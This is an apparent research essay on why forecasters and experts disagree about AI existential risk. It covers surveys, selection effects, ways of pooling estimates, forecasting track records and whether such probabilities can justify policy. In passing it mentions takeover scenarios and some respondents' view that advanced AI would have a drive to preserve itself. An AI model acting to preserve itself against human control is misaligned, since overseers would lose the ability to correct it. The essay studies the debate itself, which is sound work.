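The two groups in the 2023 project had different headline numbers but agreed about much else. Asked whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. For a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, they gave 30% and 40% respectively. But the sceptics' median estimate of the year by which AI would have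 replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

So the sceptics mostly expected trouble later. If their 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They could hold both views if they thought the danger would grow over the centuries, or that most of these bad outcomes would not permanently destroy civilisation.

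This also makes the dispute hard to settle soon. In the XPT, the participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. When both sides predict the same events for 2030, we can't use those events to judge who is right about 2100.

### Knowledge of the safety arguments

The participants in these projects had at least heard each other's arguments, but many AI researchers may not have. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

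Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI 1.57 on average. Academics rated it 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

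The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, and 33% knew at most the name of the alignment problem. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but this can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so each group could argue that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

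None of this shows who is right. Learning the arguments may make people worried because the arguments are good, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and those who find the first article unconvincing may stop there. The sample is also a weak basis for comparing groups, because only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the work, and 90% of the people Field contacted didn't reply.

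A before-and-after comparison is a little more informative about causes. At the Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 15 of the 89 people surveyed had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates after the event and none lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that before the event, familiarity with the subject didn't predict people's estimates, unlike in Field's survey. Hearing the case does seem to make people who know little about the subject more worried, at least right after the event. But there was no comparison group, an author of the book was the main speaker, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

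The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could restate the opposing arguments, so ignorance can't explain their views. It is a more plausible explanation for the views of researchers who have never looked into AI safety.

### How fast AI improves, and what happens then

Two people may disagree about p(doom) because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they expect different consequences from the same AI. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreements about AI's effect on the economy are mainly about speed. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues concluded the opposite in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

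They asked academic economists to forecast US economic growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid-progress scenario, and to say how likely that scenario was. They fitted a curve to each economist's answers and pooled the curves, which gave one wide distribution of possible growth rates. Its variance, a measure of spread, is the sum of four parts. For growth by 2030 they were:

| Source of the spread | One person's uncertainty | Disagreement between people |
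|---|---|---|
| How fast AI progresses | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| What happens at a given speed | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Disagreement about consequences contributed about 50 times as much as disagreement about speed, but the economists' own uncertainty accounted for more than 80% of the total.

The 0.3% is so low because these economists didn't expect even rapid progress to change growth much. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to annual growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. But when they assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

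Some of the disagreement about consequences may be disagreement about technology. Two economists could both assume the rapid scenario while one pictures better robots than the other. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility but think the effect was small, because the written explanations suggested fairly similar assumptions. They also acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views about AI progress.

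We can't apply the 50 to 1 ratio to extinction, where rapid progress might have an effect much larger than one percentage point. After the tournament, the XPT organisers asked some participants about extinction again, this time assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Without that assumption, the AI experts in this group gave a median probability of 2% for extinction by 2100, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. With it, the medians were 6% and 1%, a ratio of six. For extinction by 2200, they were 7% and 3%, a ratio of just over two. Agreeing that the technology will arrive therefore reduces the ratio by a fairly small amount, and extending the deadline reduces it much more. The size of the first effect is uncertain, because the ratio for 2100 fell to three when the technology was defined differently, in terms of very fast economic growth. The follow-up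 also defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

Carlsmith's reviewers fit the same pattern. Kokotajlo and Thorstad disagreed far more about what dangerous systems would lead to than about whether such systems would be possible.

### Who gets asked

The highest medians come from people whose job is to reduce these risks. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the median was 25%. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers had a mean of 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The survey's organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards high estimates, because few people devote their careers to preventing something they consider nearly impossible.

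This kind of selection can create a large gap even if nobody's work changes their mind. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers put the risk at 30% and the other 9,000 put it at 2%. If 20% of the worried ones and 1% of the rest go into AI safety, the field will have 200 worried researchers and 90 others. The median estimate would be 2% in a survey of all AI researchers and 30% in a survey of the safety field.

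One critic of the Summit survey complained of a further filter, saying that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas. He said they had then given attendees memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. He estimated that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

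A more representative guest list wouldn't necessarily have lowered the median. Another commenter named several groups that the Summit's usual circle leaves out, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. Many of the academics would probably have given lower numbers, but the other two groups would probably have given higher ones.

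Selection affected the XPT as well. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their title mostly on short-range questions. If "nothing dramatic happens" is usually the right answer to such questions, tournaments will tend to reward people who start from that assumption, whether or not it holds for transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the XPT's own short-range questions was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use those questions to determine which group's views selection has distorted more.

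Selection means we can't treat the agreement of 59 Summit attendees as 59 separate pieces of evidence. It doesn't make their opinions wrong, though. People who study a volcano because they think it is dangerous may be right.

### Social and commercial pressure

People may also give a number they don't quite believe. Coxon thinks AI executives understate their fear, and Huang thinks some of the alarm is good for business, but neither offered data. An AI company has reasons to exaggerate the danger, because a technology that could end the world also sounds extremely valuable, and reasons to play it down, because frightened voters may want the technology regulated. Listing these motives doesn't show which effect is stronger.

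The surveys give only hints about how people's jobs affect their answers. Field's roughly 18 industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but less inclined to say that safety work wastes time. In the economists' study, people who worked on AI in industry and policy expected growth of 5.3% by 2050 under rapid progress, while economists expected 3.5%. The people working on AI may have a commercial interest in expecting faster growth, or they may understand the technology better.

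There is somewhat better evidence that people pay attention to their friends and colleagues. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new information, though they note that it could also reflect a wish to fit in.

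The XPT gives some reason to think that public image isn't the main cause of disagreement. Its participants mostly argued under anonymous usernames, so a high or low forecast could do little for a company's share price or a researcher's fame, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. However, social pressure may have shaped participants' beliefs before they took part.

Researchers could measure dishonesty more directly with a method that social scientists use for embarrassing questions. Each employee of an AI company privately tosses a coin. She says "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether she thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. A "yes" reveals little about any one person, but if 70% of employees say "yes", about 40% of them think the risk is that high, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Comparing that 40% with the share of the same employees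 who say so under their own names would show how much they were holding back.

### Combining estimates that disagree

Surveys usually reduce their answers to a single number, and the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.5%, 3%, 20% and 70%. The mean is 18.7%, the median is 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 2.4%. To calculate the last figure, we turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five results, take the fifth root and turn that back into a probability.

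The three rules also respond very differently when one person changes her answer:

| | Original answers | 70% becomes 90% | 0.01% becomes 0.000001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.7% | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the two most worried people, who contribute 18 of its 18.7 percentage points. It is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the five has the correct picture of AI but has no idea which, just as the passenger in the earlier example should average over safe and doomed planes. It works less well when each person knows something the others don't. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their mean is 80%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. This is one reason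 the average of well-calibrated forecasts can be badly calibrated. Karger and colleagues averaged their economists' forecasts anyway, because they wanted to show the full range of opinion rather than make the most accurate prediction.

Under the geometric mean of odds, one person's move from one in a million to one in ten thousand changes the pooled odds by about the same factor as a move from 1% to 50%, because each multiplies that person's odds by about 100. That makes sense if the five people's errors are about equally likely to multiply or divide the true odds by any given factor. If everyone learns something that multiplies their odds by ten, the pooled odds also rise tenfold, and the 2.4% becomes 19.8%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the result depends on whether we update before or after averaging. Updating the pooled 18.7% gives 69.7%, while updating all five people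 and then averaging gives 39.2%. The two results agree only if we also give more weight to the people whose views made the new evidence more likely.

The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to tiny numbers, which people choose carelessly and which depend heavily on the answer format. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other answers are. Seven XPT participants put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, so the group's geometric mean would have been zero.

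The median is a good choice when some answers may be mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a "50%" that means "I don't know". On the XPT questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute also found the participants' median more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. But if the person who answered 70% has seen an unreleased system that the others haven't, the median discards the most important answer.

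Whichever rule is used to combine answers, readers can't tell from the result alone whether people agreed. Five people who all said 3% would have the same median as the five in the example. The result also depends on how many people from each group took part. On extinction by 2100, the XPT collected answers from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. A single median for all 117 would have been much closer to the superforecasters' 0.38% than to the experts' 3%, mainly because the institute had recruited three times as many superforecasters.

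## What track records show about judgements of this kind

Nobody has a track record of forecasting whether humanity will handle transformative AI wisely. Humanity will go through this only once, and asking more people doesn't make up for that. If a thousand researchers each say 10%, they are all forecasting the same event, and we can't judge from one outcome whether 10% was a sensible number.

Open Philanthropy points out that old long-range forecasts on other subjects, the obvious substitute, are often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check when it comes due, for example because nobody reliably collects the relevant figures any more. Researchers have managed to score only a handful of collections of forecasts. Those least related to our question are about measurable quantities in experts' own fields, and the most closely related are about AI.

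### Experts' ranges in their own fields

Studies that use Cooke's classical model test experts on questions with known answers before using their forecasts, which also shows how well the experts judge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 such studies from 2006 to early 2015. More than two-thirds of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical accuracy. A perfectly calibrated expert would score that low only about one time in twenty.

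Panels use about 14 test questions on average. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, one or two of the 14 true values should fall outside them. If her medians are well placed and she misses about equally often on the high and low sides, she won't fail the test until about six values fall outside. She could also fail by guessing consistently too high or too low, so we can't infer the number of missed ranges from the failure rate alone. But either fault is serious in someone answering questions about her own field.

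Some experts are reliably better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies with 530 experts and compared the real panels with versions in which each panel's answers were randomly shuffled among its members. Performance varied far more among the real experts than among the shuffled ones, so luck alone can't explain the differences. Weighting experts by their performance also beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, on questions not used to calculate the weights.

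The same data show that surveys lose useful information when they collect only best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Their median estimates averaged 533, but the true number was 200. The median of the experts' combined probability distributions was quite close to 200.

Agreement among experts is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels with 698 experts and found that a panel's level of agreement didn't predict its performance. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be the better ones in panels that were accurate overall, but the worse ones in inaccurate panels. So if most AI researchers came to agree on a p(doom) of 5%, their agreement alone would be little evidence that 5% was right.

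These experts were also answering easier questions, because the contaminated beef existed and scientists had measured contamination many times before. People who forecast an AI catastrophe have no such measurements to learn from, so we have no reason to expect them to be better calibrated.

### Political events up to five years ahead

Whether governments will act wisely is largely a political question, and Tetlock ran the best-known test of political experts. While a junior member of a committee on American-Soviet relations in 1984, he noticed that renowned experts confidently contradicted one another. He then collected forecasts from 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience (A Medley of Potpourri, *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, 2019). They rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next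 election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). The project ran for almost 20 years, and Tetlock published the results in 2005.

Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that across some 28,000 predictions, the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, but confirm that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. When predicting changes in government policy, the category closest to decisions about AI, experts also had trouble beating the base rate, which is how often such changes usually happen.

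The more accurate experts differed from the others in their style of thinking, but not in their politics, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock called the less accurate group hedgehogs. They applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. The more accurate group, whom he called foxes, used many ideas and were happy to say "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better and sometimes also beat the more-of-the-same rule. This is a reason to discount a p(doom) near 0% or 100% that rests on a single theory of how AI will behave, but a fairly weak one, because a theory can be true even if people who rely on one theory usually forecast badly.

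In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament to find out whether anyone could do better. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams answered hundreds of questions, generally about events between a month and a year away. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. Its most accurate members became known as superforecasters.

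*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 members of this team made on 344 questions. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. An hour of training in probability roughly halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, but forecasters with two or three years' practice were no better calibrated than those with one year's. People who considered themselves experts on a question were hardly more accurate than other forecasters.

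Many of the questions were about collective decisions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. So people can give well-calibrated probabilities for what governments and institutions will do, at least over short periods (the average question stayed open for 114 days).

The tournament is much less informative about small probabilities, because IARPA tried to leave out questions about events that were less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters who said they were certain were right only 84% of the time, partly because IARPA had removed most of the questions on which certainty was justified. Still, Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Thorstad's one in five million leave almost no room for error, while these forecasters were wrong about one time in six when they claimed certainty.

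### Bombs and borders, 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked some much longer-range questions, and by 2022 all those that looked up to 25 years ahead had come due. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same thing, and also how likely various national borders were to change. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts:

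| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always saying 0% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always giving the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The second row uses the true frequency of change over the 25 years, which nobody could have known in advance, so it is hard to beat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat it easily. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country became a declared nuclear power and 9% to the rest. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over anyone else.

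*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures discrimination in another way. Given one randomly chosen case in which a country went nuclear and one in which it didn't, the proliferation specialists' 25-year forecasts would give the first a higher probability 97% of the time, and the generalists' 89%. The follow-up attributes such high figures partly to fairly easy questions and partly to unusually gifted forecasters.

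This is probably the most encouraging evidence we have, because it concerns what governments will do with a dangerous technology over decades. But it depends on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Only 15 of the participants were proliferation specialists, four in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. About 65% of all answers were zero, but participants answered in steps of 10% and were told to round down to zero if the probability was closer to 0% than to 10%, so we can't tell whether anyone could distinguish a 3% chance from a 0.3% chance.

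Expertise may have helped in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons because scientists understand what it takes to build one, while nobody has an equally good theory of why borders move. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might be enough to predict proliferation, including whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it believes its existence is under threat. Forecasting which countries will be able to build very powerful AI may be a similar problem, since it depends on chips and electricity, which people can measure. Forecasting whether rival governments will keep an agreement to limit AI seems closer to forecasting border changes, at which specialists did no better than other educated people.

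### The first 38 answers from the XPT

Participants in the XPT, whose views on long-run risk are on record, also answered questions about AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, about as badly as the bottom 3% of participants.

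Individual participants did not beat two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, and it did not beat the trend method.

Simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. We should therefore be careful about applying the result to catastrophe. A method that always predicts no change will be right about human extinction every year until it happens, so we can't use its good record to estimate when extinction might happen.

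Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the average probabilities they had given to what AI actually achieved:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
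| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we had trusted the two groups equally beforehand, the Olympiad result alone should have led us to favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 on questions of this kind (8.6% divided by 2.3%). Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which is too high because the four results all reflect the same fast progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

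On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress, and the experts were further off. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A habit of expecting slow change would explain why superforecasters did better than experts on these questions and worse on AI.

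The two sides disagree about whether that habit gives the right answer on AI catastrophe. Overall accuracy scores don't help resolve this, because they were almost unrelated to participants' estimates of long-run risk. A real connection could be too weak to show up in only 38 questions, especially since participants' scores were so close together.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts of AI have mostly erred in the same direction. In October 2026 Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. The table shows some of his examples, along with a LEAP forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in the spring.

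| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| LEAP experts: longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
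| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, and it was wrong by almost three decades. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

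Todd blames two mistakes for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%. On many tests, steady progress means that the score doubles at regular intervals, so a model may go from 10% to 20% as quickly as it went from 2% to 4%.

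Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for a year later was lower than theirs, which shows how much the claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress depends on whom we ask.

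On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate by 0.39 points between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and its experts raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters had started lower, so the two groups are now closer together.

### From capabilities to decisions

Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they correctly expected it to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They must therefore have overestimated how quickly a given ability would change the economy, and the two mistakes roughly cancelled out. So the underestimates of AI's abilities do not imply that forecasts of catastrophe or unwise decisions are too low by a similar amount.

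Faster progress affects forecasts of whether humanity will handle transformative AI wisely mainly by changing how long people have to prepare. Suppose a forecaster thinks humanity has a 40% chance of deciding wisely if transformative AI is 15 years away and a 20% chance if it is five years away. If she considers the shorter period 25% likely, her overall probability is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%. If recent progress persuades her that the shorter period is 75% likely, her overall probability falls to 25%. A forecaster who thinks governments act only when danger is visible might raise his estimate on the same news. Similarly, three of the worried participants in the 2023 project lowered their risk estimates after GPT-4's release.

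The XPT's climate results suggest a less hopeful pattern. Participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, which depend heavily on subsidies, regulation and investment, and underestimated progress in AI capabilities, which depends more on the efforts of a few companies. If forecasters tend to underestimate what a determined company can build and overestimate how quickly societies organise themselves, their forecasts of how wisely humanity will handle transformative AI will be too optimistic. But this pattern rests on two climate questions, and hydrogen may have stayed expensive for technical reasons unrelated to collective decisions.

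Scored forecasts of AI laws, treaties or company conduct would be much better evidence, but very few exist. The nearest thing is the record of the State of AI Report, an investment firm's annual review, which makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Their subjects include policy, industry and safety. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), for example, predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents.

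A success rate of 48% is hard to interpret. It would be impressive if well-informed people had given the average prediction a 20% chance and poor if they had given it 80%, but the predictions come without probabilities, so we can't check their calibration. The firm also grades its own predictions. Correctly predicting that a rule will be introduced doesn't require judging whether the rule is good.

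### Why waiting teaches us so little

Humanity's survival would be weak evidence of who was right, as the earlier comparison of forecasts of 10% and 0.1% showed, and it would distinguish even less between the XPT's two groups. If AI doesn't cause human extinction by 2100, that outcome will favour the median superforecaster, who said 0.38%, over the median AI expert, who said 3%, by a factor of only 1.03 (0.9962/0.97). To reach a ratio of ten to one, we would have to see about 86 civilisations like ours all survive.

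The near future is even less informative. For the two groups' forecasts of extinction by 2030, the factor is about 1.0002.

Waiting to see what happens also favours whoever gives the lower number, because forecasts of extinction can be scored only if someone is left to score them. The 0.38% forecaster would then come out slightly ahead of the 3% forecaster, even if the true risk was 3% or 30%. Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, they would get 0.004 and 0.030 respectively. If extinction did happen, they would get 5.6 and 3.5, so the 3% forecaster would do better.

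In 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters about nuclear war, a disaster that most people might survive. Proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war in those ten years, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73 (lower is better). They add that we will never know whether the true yearly risk from 1997 to 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of getting through those 25 years without a war would have been 28%.

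The specialists were better than everyone else at forecasting proliferation, but this doesn't help us choose between the two groups' longer forecasts of nuclear war, because those were almost the same. The specialists' average was 29% for the next 50 years and 40% for the next 100, compared with 30% and 42% for everyone else.

### What questions that resolve sooner could add

Forecasts of smaller events can show which forecasters are more accurate much sooner than waiting to see whether humanity survives. Suppose a worried forecaster gives each of ten warning signs a 30% chance of appearing by 2030, and a sceptic gives each 10%. If three of them appear, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by 4.6 to 1. If only one does, it favours the sceptic by 3.2 to 1. These ratios assume that the signs are independent, since ten signs that always appeared together would provide only as much evidence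 as one.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, and a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Others ask about:

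- when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear
- US spending on computer research and development
- the share of people in work or looking for it in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies
- the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services
- global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, direct air capture, and electricity from wind and sun
- public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths
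- the use of nuclear weapons with significant casualties

The answers will also show whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead have different views of existential risk from people who are accurate two or three years ahead. If they do, that would be better evidence about whom to believe than the 38 questions scored so far. But worried and sceptical participants agreed on shorter-run indicators, which limits how much we can learn from the answers.

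None of these questions is about how well governments or companies make decisions about AI. LEAP's question about whether a government will restrict an AI system's first release by 2030 comes closer, but the median expert and the median superforecaster both said 50%. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so we won't be able to judge either median from the outcome.

A useful record would need many decisions of the same kind. For example, each time an AI company reports a serious safety failure, forecasters could estimate the chance that it will delay the product, that a regulator will open an inquiry within 90 days, and that a similar failure will happen within a year. After 50 cases, we could check whether events the forecasters called 70% likely had happened about 70% of the time. To test forecasts of wisdom, we would also need independent reviewers to grade how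 wisely the company and the regulator responded, using only information available to them at the time and without knowing the outcome.

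## Whether such a probability should guide decisions

A government can't use forecasters' past results to choose between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and the AI experts' 3%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think it shouldn't use either. Their argument is roughly this:

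1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. If it relies on a probability, it has to justify the probability too.
2. Only three things can justify a probability: similar past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's proven judgement.
3. No past case is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory is good enough to calculate its probability.
5. Nobody has proven judgement about events of this kind.
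6. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI.

They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them. They want governments to adopt AI policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development.

### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download. Companies and users would lose something valuable because of a speculative risk, and officials who cited a 10% chance of extinction would have to explain where the 10% came from.

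Some people who are very worried about AI accept this premise. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours about a defendant, even though some are informative. She thinks that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules. But meeting high standards takes time. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. Cotra thinks a similar delay could be deadly with AI. She still hopes that researchers can agree in time on enough facts to justify technical standards, partly because fast progress also produces evidence quickly.

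The first premise also covers only one side of the decision. A government that allows a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they didn't choose, and it owes them a justification too. A reader of the essay made a related objection, that uncertainty can support restrictions as well as count against them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a probability claim with no similar past cases to support it. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions because restrictions limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts.

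### Past cases and theory

In 1662 the merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone could check his sums. There is no such check for a p(doom), but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. Even an insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison. People have compared AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss all of these because none helps us estimate whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

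This is convincing for extinction as a whole, but less so for the political parts of the question, because governments have negotiated arms treaties and regulated dangerous industries many times.

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a civilisation-ending impact. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use these to work out how often large ones should occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. The closest attempts estimate the computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but they don't address loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises do, but he still has to judge how probable each one is.

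*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) answers critics of such judgements by arguing that people can't avoid making them. Suppose engineers study every planned Mars rocket and conclude, without a formal model, that a landing by 2050 is "very unlikely". The same phrase describes reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, so a percentage is more informative. In June 2026, Tetlock similarly complained about experts who call something "a distinct possibility", which he said can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

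Alexander also says that a probability does not replace reasoning. Someone who cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe is reporting what a knowledgeable person concluded, and anyone who wants Bengio's reasons can read his work.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. Alexander's defence of such probabilities shows that Hubinger's 10% can be meaningful, but not that a government is justified in restricting people's freedom because of it.

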